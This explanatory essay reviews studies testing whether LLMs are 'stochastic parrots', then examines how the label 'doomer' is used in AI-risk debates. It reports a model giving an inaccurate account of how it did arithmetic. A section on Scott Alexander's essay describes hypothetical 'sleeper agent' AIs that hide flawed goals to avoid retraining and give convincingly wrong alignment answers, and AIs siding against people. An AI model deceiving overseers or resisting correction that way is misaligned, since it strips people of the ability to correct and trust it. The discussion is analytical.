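Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), at the University of Vermont, tested the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They counted both surface syntax and token co-occurrence as surface patterns, and stressed that they were testing a claim people often attach to the phrase, not the phrase itself. The likely wording and the right meaning normally coincide, so a good answer could come from either. The researchers therefore designed tasks in which familiar patterns would help little or even hinder. They made up languages in which a correct answer looks very improbable as text, described the rules in plain English, and gave no example of a complete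 answer.

They tested five setups, with 50 attempts at each task: GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on, the same model with that mode off, the fully open model OLMo 2, and Llama 3 70B. Llama was the only base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. (The appendix lists the older GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o.) All of them were well behind the best models of 2026, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what language models can do.

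The easiest tasks tested whether a model merely echoes odd material in its prompt. One prompt listed dozens of letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as VF and QT, and asked for a story in a language built from them. Another gave the same list but asked for a story in English. In GPT-4o's median story, the rare pairs made up 57 percent of all letter pairs when the prompt asked for them and 0.2 percent when it asked for English. The figures were 71 and 0.6 percent for OLMo, and 63 and 2 percent for Qwen with thinking on. Seeing the list had a detectable effect on every model, so surface patterns still had some influence. Llama's results showed no detectable difference between the two prompts.

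In other tasks, models had to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending *-qw*. One version of the prompt included an instruction that the extra verb should feel random. The researchers compared the two verbs in each clause using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for words with closely related meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The median fell from 0.90 to 0.20 with the added instruction. The instruction does not mention any particular words, so a model can follow it only by using some measure of how words are related. The results were often clumsy. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", with the ending on the wrong verb.

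The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation marks. The first sentence works like this:

| English | Translation | Rules used |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive |
| mother's | 756 | 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female, 6 is the possessive for other words |
| cat | 8 | 8 is a cat |
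| was happy | 95! | 9 is "to be", 5 also marks the past, ! is a positive emotion |

A zero replaces each space and a dash ends each sentence, so the first sentence becomes 354075608095!- and the second becomes 3408607095#-. The prompt gave the numbers and punctuation marks in words, so a model could not produce the answer by copying characters.

With thinking on, Qwen produced the right 26 characters in four of its 50 attempts, and several other attempts were off by a single digit. Typing the 11 symbols at random would produce the right answer about once in 10²⁷ tries. On a scale where 1 means identical to the answer, Qwen's median similarity was 0.65, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen did far worse with thinking off.

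A companion task used letters. The ending that marked the present tense in one invented language marked the past in the other, and Mary's mother became "she-before-Mary". Every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did. This is weaker evidence than the digit task provides, because copying pieces of the prompt would also beat random strings, and Llama sometimes just copied the original sentence.

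One control used a program that does nearly what the parrot hypothesis says language models do. Infini-gram, a modern n-gram model, finds the longest piece of a prompt that occurs in a body of text and predicts whatever usually followed it there. Zimmerman and colleagues ran it on eight collections of training text, the largest containing 4.6 trillion tokens. They gave it 12 prompts from the two translation tasks, some of which already included part of the answer. Its most likely next token was part of the correct continuation only once, and it never matched the first three characters. They also searched the collections for 19 phrases from the tasks and their answers, and found only one, on unrelated pages about embroidery software and email links.

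The study has limits, though they do little to explain the four exact answers. The researchers looked only at outputs, so they cannot say what the models represent internally, and they do not claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. They developed the tasks in trials with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and ChatGPT later seemed to recall part of a rule, so they could not completely rule out a leak. A copying error left two of the three versions of one story prompt identical. So far, they have analyzed only part of a larger set of tasks.

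Their conclusion that the hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs" has less support. Llama failed the digit task, and its stories were inconclusive. Its choice of verbs shifted in the right direction, from a similarity of 0.87 to 0.34, but it produced only 68 usable pairs under one prompt and 131 under the other. Qwen produced more than a thousand under each. GPT-3's arithmetic is stronger evidence about base models.

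A defender of the hypothesis could reply that models have seen countless examples of people following instructions and are simply continuing that pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that this is a pattern. But a person can know that they should follow instructions without knowing what a particular instruction requires, as they would if it were written in an alien language. If "pattern" includes working out what a new rule requires, the hypothesis no longer limits models to surface patterns, and it would describe people equally well.

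### Looking inside the network

The 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot also included the claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can test this by looking for a world model inside a network. The classic experiment used Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small network on millions of games written only as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99.9 percent of the time.

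The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity to flip a disc. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

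Researchers at Anthropic have since made similar edits in a commercial LLM. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas, which the prompt had not mentioned, as a step toward "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model often picked a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. In one couplet, activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

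The same researchers studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one. It had calculated the sum one way and repeated a human explanation of another, so a single exchange contained both real computation and something close to parroting. The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what can happen in such a model but not how often.

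A network can also predict well with a poor model of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then adapted it to estimate the forces on the planets. Its estimates did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that fitted them best made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers also found that networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. A network trained to predict may keep track of only the information it uses for its predictions.

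These experiments refute the claim that a system trained on sequences of symbols cannot contain any model of what the symbols describe. We don't yet know how accurate and general such models are in the largest LLMs, and the planet example is a good reason not to assume they are accurate or general.

### Why "it only predicts the next token" doesn't settle the matter

Some people think that no experiment of this kind can matter, because a language model only ever predicts the next token. The description is accurate as far as it goes, but it excludes very little. By the rules of probability, the chance of any text *w₁*, *w₂*, …, *wₙ* is

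P(*w₁*, …, *wₙ*) = P(*w₁*) · P(*w₂* | *w₁*) · … · P(*wₙ* | *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*)

Any way of assigning probabilities to texts can be reproduced one token at a time, including one that matches what an excellent mathematician would write. Producing text this way therefore doesn't limit how good the text can be. Any limit must come from something else, such as the size of the network, the amount of computation it does for each token or how its developers trained it.

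In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a system cannot have an ability because its operations can be described in simple, unimpressive terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument needs the further premise that nothing that works this way could have the ability.

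Sometimes people can supply that premise. A model that sees only the last five words cannot make a verb agree with a subject ten words back. Researchers have also proved limits on transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, but these limits depend on how people use the network. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they write out intermediate steps than if they must answer at once.

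The description also leaves out most of what happens after initial training. Lin says the slogan confuses a training objective with a finished system. Later training on worked solutions and people's ratings changes the same internal settings that hold what a model learned from text. In mathematics and programming, developers can also use software to check a model's answers. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable, even if people seldom write such steps. The model still predicts the next token, but its probabilities no longer estimate what is likely in human writing. Developers also connect models to other software. GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

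Kempt and Lavie conclude that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but not those trained to reason step by step. They think a model that uses its own written steps to correct itself is doing a kind of reasoning, but that this reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and contact with the world. The gap between Qwen's results with thinking on and off fits this view. But they overstate how well the metaphor suited early models, since GPT-3 could already do sums that it had probably never seen. They also make the redescription mistake when they say that LLMs remain incapable of valid deduction because their output depends on probabilities. A proof that passes Lean's checks is a valid deduction regardless of how it was produced.

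### Where models still fail

Stating falsehoods fluently is the failure that best fits the name "stochastic parrot". The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models factual questions and measures what share of the questions a model doesn't get right receive a wrong answer rather than a response such as "I don't know". In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

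All four models are LLMs, so a high rate of guessing cannot be a fixed property of LLMs. A low rate does not prove understanding either, since a model that refused every question would score zero. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited their main ideas to the model with the highest rate of the four. A model can evidently guess at facts it does not know and also find new mathematics, so evidence of one does not refute evidence of the other.

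Other failures suggest that models' understanding may be incoherent. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time but often could not apply them. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then said that the word did not rhyme. A person who can explain a concept can usually use it, so examiners can ask only for the explanation. The researchers argued that such a test is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

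Zimmerman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. GPT-4 had scored 86 percent on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, but the OpenAI model they tested failed almost completely at a short translation into digits. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the warning against inferring a general ability from an exam score applies to them too.

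Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, go further and argue that human-like performance does not establish a human-like mind. Better performance may only strengthen the illusion that fluent text creates. This argument is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but it is much weaker against the digit task, where the output matched an answer key and the evidence did not depend on anyone's impression of it.

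Under the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, surface patterns explain *everything* a model does. A few clear exceptions therefore refute it, even if many of the model's other answers do come from surface patterns. The failures instead support a weaker claim, that LLMs often depend on shallow cues and fail unpredictably when the cues mislead them. This claim is well supported for the models researchers have tested, but anyone who relies on a newer model has to check how far it still holds.

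### What test scores cannot decide

None of these results affects the parts of the 2021 description that concern communicative intent and accountability. Lin's example of accountability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot without needing to assess the chatbot's abilities. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible.

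Some critics think little is left of the parrot thesis once it concerns only intent and accountability. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, grants that LLMs lack consciousness, intentions and a human kind of understanding, but replies that this just means an artificial intelligence is not a human one. Lakel thinks the thesis is no help in predicting what such systems will be able to do or in deciding where to allow them. Lakel is right about prediction but unfair about the rest. The question of who answers for a machine's statements has practical consequences, and Bender and her co-authors raised it before most people had used a chatbot.

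Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, instead attacks the theory of meaning behind the thesis. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, a model can use the word "justice" correctly once it has mastered the word's relations to others like "law", "fairness" and "crime", and demanding more is as pointless as demanding that a calculator grasp what "1+2" truly means. But defining language as text makes any good model of text a good model of language, just as defining meaning as a relation to intentions makes the same model lack meaning. Both conclusions follow from the definitions alone, so neither is a basis for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem.

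Experiments have refuted some of the claims that people make with the parrot label: that surface statistics explain everything LLMs do, that a model trained only on text cannot do simple sums, and that such training cannot produce any internal model of a world. Researchers still have not settled how coherent and general those internal models are, how much a base model can do without further training, or how often the best current systems fall back on shallow cues. Whether a model means what it writes depends mostly on what "meaning" is, while law and custom determine whether anyone is accountable for the text.

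Lin describes "stochastic parrots" as a scoped argument that turns into a folk theory when people use it as a general account of LLMs. People can also keep believing that general account despite the evidence without using the phrase. As of April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated in their author policies that LLMs and generative AI "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The policies did not mention parrots, but the two organizations presented a disputed claim about what the technology can do as fact and used it to justify their rules. Lin suggests asking instead which creative or critical tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system performs them.

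## What does "doomer" mean, and whom does it describe?

Researchers could test the "stochastic parrot" claim because it concerns what a machine does. "Doomer" describes people, and whether it fits someone depends on which of several meanings the speaker intends. Some of those meanings are older than the current argument about AI.

By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil were using the word "doomer". They expected oil production to decline for good and society to collapse as a result. Some who called themselves doomers had not given up. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, urged his readers to modify their homes and consider not having children, and Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Ten years later, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a young man in dark clothes, smoking, who had stopped trying. The drawing was one of a family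 of mocking cartoons with names modeled on "boomer".

"Doomer" reached a wider public in 2019, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to such pessimism because he thought it led to the same inaction as denying climate change. Other writers used "doomer" for someone who is gloomy about everything. *Don't be a doomer*, an essay on the economics blog *Noahpinion*, attributes both fringe beliefs about Covid and exaggerated fears about the climate to the same people.

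People called AI doomers mostly don't fit these descriptions. Many are enthusiastic about technology in general but make an exception for AI. They also tend to want action on the risks of AI, the opposite of the inaction Mann was complaining about.

### Who counts as a doomer?

In the debate over AI, "doomer" has at least three meanings. The broadest covers anyone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. That includes the heads of several leading AI companies, who signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to prioritize reducing this risk. A narrower meaning covers people who think extinction is very likely, such as Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The third covers people who think nothing can be done, a meaning that is common in discussions of climate change but rare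 in those about AI.

Four imaginary people each estimate the risk if AI development continues as it is and the risk if governments impose a pause.

| Person | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Wants a pause? | "Worth acting on" | "Very likely" | "Nothing can be done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 2% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | 25% | 30% | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | 95% | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
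| David | 95% | 95% | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ben thinks a pause would hold back the careful companies and let careless ones overtake them, so he wants more safety research instead. Ana is much less worried than Ben, but she campaigns for a pause because she thinks it would cut the risk by three percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 240 million fewer deaths in expectation. The case for a pause depends on how much it would change the risk, which nobody can work out from the level of risk alone.

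Somebody could call any of these four a doomer, but Ana and David disagree about how likely extinction is, whether anything would help and what governments should do. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed separate terms for different ranges of probability: "AGI-wary" for people between about 2 and 20 percent, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80 percent and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) On this scale Ana is wary, Ben is alarmed, and Clara and David are grim. Bensinger also suggested terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, which is sensible because Clara and David would vote differently.

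People who think doom is likely are not necessarily fatalists. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay written for them, advises enjoying some of what they value now while continuing to work for the future. The author expects that most of the value still lies ahead.

### A doomer at 33 percent

The blogger Scott Alexander is hard to classify. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander (2023) put the chance that AI kills everyone at "probably around 33%" and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He also listed others' estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35%, while Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%. The median machine learning researcher in one survey said 5 to 10%.

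Alexander is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks the risk is worth acting on, but not if it means someone who expects extinction, because he thought humanity would more likely survive, "at least for a little while". He uses the word inconsistently. The essay's title treats being a doomer as a matter of degree and implies that he is one to some extent. But in the essay he discusses his argument with "the doomers" as if they were other people, and at one point "other doomers" seems to mean people whose estimates are above 50 percent.

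In the essay, Alexander asked whether helpful AIs would arrive before one that could invent, in secret and against resistance, a weapon that kills everyone. He expected that they would, because many weaker systems would come first, some as clever as the greatest human scientists and still willing to do useful work. These systems might solve the alignment problem or prepare defenses, or they might fail badly enough to frighten people into slowing down.

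Pessimists reply that the helpers may be "sleeper agents". An AI with flawed goals would know that people would retrain it if it revealed them, so it would behave well and wait. If people asked it to solve alignment, it would give them a convincing but wrong answer.

Alexander then set out the disagreements between the two sides. One is whether AIs become single-minded gradually or all at once. He expected people to die if the switch happened around the level of a very clever human, but to muddle through if it came only far above that level. The two sides also disagree about whether AIs would side with one another against people, whether people can check a solution they could not have invented, and how hard it is to make a weapon that kills everyone. The gradual progress of the previous few years reassured him, and a sudden jump in ability would presumably have worried him more.

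Alexander's view is therefore a forecast with reasons, and it is fairly clear what would change it. A reader told only whether he is a doomer would not learn the forecast, the reasons for it, or what would change it.

### Is p(doom) a better way to class people?

A person's p(doom), their stated probability of catastrophe, is less exact than it looks because people disagree on what counts as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The sample is tiny, but the difference matters because someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance, and survival without control a further 30 percent, could report a p(doom) of 10 or 40 percent. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also complained that the term can refer to a takeover by AI, human extinction from any cause or the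 loss of everything valuable.

The number also mixes a prediction about machines with one about people. If only an advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom | someone builds it)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone builds such a system and a 90 percent chance of doom if they do. Another reverses the two figures. Both have a p(doom) of 45 percent. But if a company announced that it was building one, the first person would expect to die, while the second would think the odds of survival were even.

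*Stop talking about p(doom)* calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word by which members of a group recognize each other, and argues that outsiders find it easy to mock. They can answer it with "doomer", which is far easier to remember than a complicated argument. The essay recommends simply telling general audiences that AI is risky.

### Ruby's objections and the replies

Ruby's LessWrong post made three complaints about "doomer". The main one was that the word reifies an identity. Ruby thought this also makes a belief harder to give up, because people don't like to be the odd one out among friends who share it. Ruby drew on the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argued that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity. Ruby admitted to having put pressure on someone to conform by reacting with surprise to their unexpected p(doom).

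Ruby's second complaint was that outsiders apply the word, often with contempt, to people who mostly haven't chosen it. The third was that the word is ambiguous. Ruby had started the post thinking that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above roughly 80 percent, then asked a few people at a party. Some agreed, but others used the word for anyone seriously worried about AI, even with a p(doom) of 5 percent, or only for a particular group of researchers around MIRI. Ruby preferred "people who assign 80+% to doom", or "AI pessimist" if a short term was needed, and thought the extra length might be an advantage because it makes talking about people more trouble than talking about arguments.

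One commenter replied that the word refers to something real, and used it for people who combine a high p(doom) with the beliefs that AI will have little effect on the world until it is suddenly powerful enough to be very dangerous, and that advanced systems will be highly rational agents. "AI pessimist" covers only the high p(doom). The commenter suggested "MIRI-style pessimist" instead, which another reader liked because it is more precise and isn't insulting.

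These beliefs probably tend to go together, but it is less clear how many people hold them. In a related discussion, one commenter guessed that about 35 percent of full-time alignment researchers motivated by extinction risk would put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Alexander reported that the average person working in alignment said about 30 percent. If that was a mean, the high group would contribute at least 28 points (0.35 × 80), and everyone else would have to average at most about 3 percent. If it was a median, both figures could easily be right. Either way, many people in the field are well below 80 percent. For this sort of reason, a commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected to talk of a single doomer movement with a single plan.

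Another reader of Ruby's post pointed out that people at AI safety organizations in Berkeley, California, used "doomer" among themselves, often without scorn. This is a good answer to the complaint about contempt but not to the other two, since a friendly word can still be ambiguous and make an opinion look like a trait.

The most practical reply was that critics need to call these people something. "AI safety" had come to cover other work, and "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Yudkowsky promoted as a replacement, had not caught on. Critics were told that the old name was inaccurate and that "doomer" was rude. The commenter chose "doomer" anyway, but promised to switch if the people concerned agreed on a name. Ruby overlooked that "AI pessimist" would also describe Bender and Gebru, who are very pessimistic about AI but savagely criticize the idea that it will kill everyone.

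The commenter is right that a large political campaign needs a name, but a critic of one claim can use a description instead. Ruby asked only for wording that makes clear who is meant, and "people who think AI will probably kill everyone" does that, even if it is clumsy.

Others doubted that the word made any difference. One blamed tribal quarrels on social media, where people are rewarded for performing to their followers, and expected avoiding "doomer" to have a negligible effect. Another predicted that critics would say the other side had started it with "AI risk deniers". Social media may well do more damage than any label, but labels could be one way it does that damage, because a short insult spreads more easily than a paragraph. The first commenter offered no evidence that the effect would be negligible, and Ruby offered none that it would be large, although psychologists have tested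 how noun labels affect judgments of people.

### Does reclaiming the word help?

Some people now use "doom" to label their own work. Liron Shapira hosts a show called "Doom Debates" and asks his guests "What's Your P(Doom)?", with a trademark symbol after the question. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom*, he interviewed Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple who work in conservative politics. Brendan helped to build the Tea Party movement, and Randan has worked under Betsy DeVos, a former education secretary. They are trying to bring Republicans, parents and faith leaders into a campaign against AI catastrophe. Shapira doubted that small legislative steps would work fast enough, and the couple defended them as a way to build a coalition.

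The show's name refers to an outcome and an argument about it, not a kind of person. Guests are also asked for their p(doom), so each has to state a belief, even if the number expresses it imperfectly. Guests like the Steinhausers make it harder to assume that everyone who fears AI comes from the same Silicon Valley circle.

Ruby expected that people might eventually neutralize "doomer" by adopting it, as some members of the rationalist community around LessWrong did with "rats", but thought the reification would remain. That seems right, and adopting the word could even make the reification worse. Someone whom strangers call a doomer can say that the word doesn't describe her. If she has put it in her profile and made friends through it, she will find it harder to lower her estimate of the risk to 3 percent. Reclaiming the word removes the insult and the complaint that outsiders chose it,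 but readers still can't tell from the word whether her estimate is 5 percent or 95 percent.

### Officials, executives and columnists in 2026

The word "doomer" became part of American politics in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind then announced that they had left too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to pace their work. Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal safety framework, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported independent oversight.

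President Trump called the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", which Axios reported under a headline about his "war on AI doomers" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, timed for the election season. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

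Sacks's phrase asserts that an organization exists, with money and a common purpose, which goes well beyond attributing a forecast to someone. Reporters could test that claim by looking for the payments and instructions. But a campaign with rich donors could still be right about the risk.

Not everyone who used the word agreed with Trump. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) uses the label in its headline, but the columnist argued that people should listen to the warnings and slow down where prudence requires it, which makes him a doomer by the widest definition. He compared AI with Mississippi steamboats, whose boiler explosions and fires killed many people both before and after Congress passed a safety law in 1852.

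*‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026), a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, gives the word yet another meaning. Its doomers are people who want to create an "evil god" in order to save the world from it, and who want "planetary governing control". The criticism has some force against people who build a technology while warning that it may kill everybody, but it doesn't describe people who want development to stop. Pacing development or accepting independent oversight also falls far short of governing the planet. The columnist admired Vice President JD Vance's reply, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!", which is what many of the people called doomers have been asking for.

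### Labels that assert a hidden creed

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, used a stronger label when he told Fox News that AI laboratories were under the influence of a "doomsday cult". He meant effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) endorsed his view and added that most people demanding panic could not explain what the technology can do. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sankar's own complaint, quoted in the column, that the ideology had taken over "the minds of our researchers".

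He explained the point of the label in an interview that October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He said that Americans would be right to worry if Coxon's warning of a 10 percent chance of human extinction were a "scientific critique", but that they could weigh it differently once they understood that it was "actually a theological critique". As evidence, he said that the movement had been thinking about AI doomsday since the early 2000s, that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers shared its worldview, that earlier predictions had failed, and that some researchers had taken up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer.

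Only the failed predictions bear on whether Coxon is right, and they are poorly chosen because neither was a forecast of extinction. One was that "ChatGPT 2.0" was too dangerous to release. Sankar presumably meant GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI held back for several months in 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The other was that AI would already have caused mass unemployment. The early date proves little, since people can think about a technology before it works, and McDermott was making fun of AI researchers' vocabulary in 1976.

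Sankar has a fair point about numbers. If most researchers belong to the same social circle, 2,000 agreeing opinions count for much less than 2,000 independent ones. Ruby also noticed that people's beliefs tend to match those of the people around them. This is a reason to give less weight to how many researchers agree and to examine the arguments more closely. Calling the warning theology gives people an excuse not to examine them.

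Nor is there anything especially religious about 10 percent. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argued against the doomers by imagining ten separate reasons why they might be wrong, each with a 20 percent chance of being correct. The probability that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Hanania, a skeptic, uses this calculation to illustrate why the doomers are probably wrong, but it still leaves them an 11 percent chance of being right. It also assumes that the ten reasons are independent. If they were all right or all wrong together, the doomers would have an 80 percent chance of being right. Nobody would call Hanania's arithmetic theology, so the number alone can't make Coxon's warning theological.

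Sankar's explanation has also varied. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’* reports a 2025 interview in which he applied "doomerism" to claims about mass unemployment and called it a way for AI companies to raise money. In the same interview, he spoke of people filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI. Some people may be cynics and others believers, but anyone who wants to dismiss a particular warning has to decide which its author is. Trump's "hoax" raises the same difficulty, because a hoaxer, unlike a cultist, does not believe the story.

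Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more careful account of a shared creed under the name "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they tried to explain why so many companies treat building AGI as an obvious goal. They argued that nobody can properly test a system for safety if nobody can say what it is for, so something other than ordinary engineering must be driving the effort. They traced the motive to these seven movements, which they said share members, ideas and a hope of technological utopia. They also linked the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They concluded that talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps the companies avoid accountability.

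Some of the evidence comes from the movements' own words. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2000 that the singularity, a transformation caused by superhuman intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. It also quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who imagined people merging with technology and fulfilling "most of the promises of religions". Globaia, which presents the bundle movement by movement, lists Yudkowsky and Alexander among the figures of rationalism and quotes LessWrong's account of its aims.

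TESCREAL and "doomer" cover different people, because Gebru and Torres were writing about those who want to build AGI as well as those who fear it. Their bundle includes Goertzel, who looks forward to the AGI that Yudkowsky dreads. Their account of who influenced whom can be checked against documents. It becomes reification when someone assumes that an effective altruist holds the other six beliefs, or concludes from this history that the person's forecast must be wrong. A person's views can also change, as Yudkowsky's did when he went from urging people to hasten the singularity to expecting that it would kill them.

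Critics can address the same ideas without diagnosing the people who hold them. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* calls longtermism and effective altruism "schools of thought" and says that it takes long-term risks seriously. Its objection is to letting AGI crowd out attention to systems that already need governing, which is specific enough for a longtermist to respond to.

### When is "doomer" a fair summary?

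"Doomer" is a fair summary when the speaker has made clear which belief it stands for, the person holds that belief, and the argument that follows is about the belief. Alexander's title narrowly meets these conditions because the essay gives his number and his reasons. Calling Clara a doomer would be fair in a conversation about people above 80 percent, though giving her number would be better. The word becomes a caricature when a speaker uses it to imply that Ana, at 5 percent, expects the end of the world, or that Amodei wants to govern the planet. Using the word to explain the belief away is reification, as when Sankar treated a probability as theology rather than science.

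Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected predictions of the end of the world without labeling the people who make them. The word "doomers" appears in the headline of Scribner (2026), *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, which reported that Huang called such predictions "not grounded in science". Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, and he may be wrong about the science. But he also praised Coxon's "great courage", said that people should take whistleblowers seriously, and thought a company should slow down or pause if it felt out of control.

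## Do labels change how people judge an idea or a person?

Ruby thought "doomer" does real harm, and whether it does is a question about psychology. People who complain that a name reifies something are claiming that those who hear the name will believe more than they otherwise would. Psychologists have tested this claim for other labels, usually by giving two groups the same information in different words.

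### Carrot-eaters

In an early experiment on nouns, Gelman and Heyman (1999, *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*) told 115 children aged five and seven about imaginary people such as Rose, who "eats a lot of carrots". Half the children then heard "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard "She eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun thought the habit would last longer and persist in more situations. The other wording describes at least as strong a liking for carrots, so the noun probably made the habit seem more permanent.

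"Doomer" is also a noun for a person, so the result fits Ruby's complaint about reification of identity. But the result comes from five-year-olds and concerns a taste for carrots, so it may not apply to how adults judge people with particular beliefs about AI.

Adults show a related effect. Six studies with 491 participants, in Italian and German, compared descriptions of people that used a noun ("Mark is a homosexual") with ones that used an adjective ("Mark is homosexual"). Participants who read the noun drew more conclusions that fitted the description and fewer that did not. They were also less ready to put the person in any other category. The pattern held for religion, sport, art and drinking as well as sexuality. The researchers also tested the reverse and found that speakers who attributed a characteristic to genes rather than training used more nouns.

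If nouns are the problem, some proposed replacements for "doomer" are better than others. Ruby's "AI pessimist" is politer and more precise but still a noun, so "pessimistic about AI" would be safer. Bensinger's "AGI-wary", "AGI-alarmed" and "AGI-grim" are adjectives, which is a small point in their favor.

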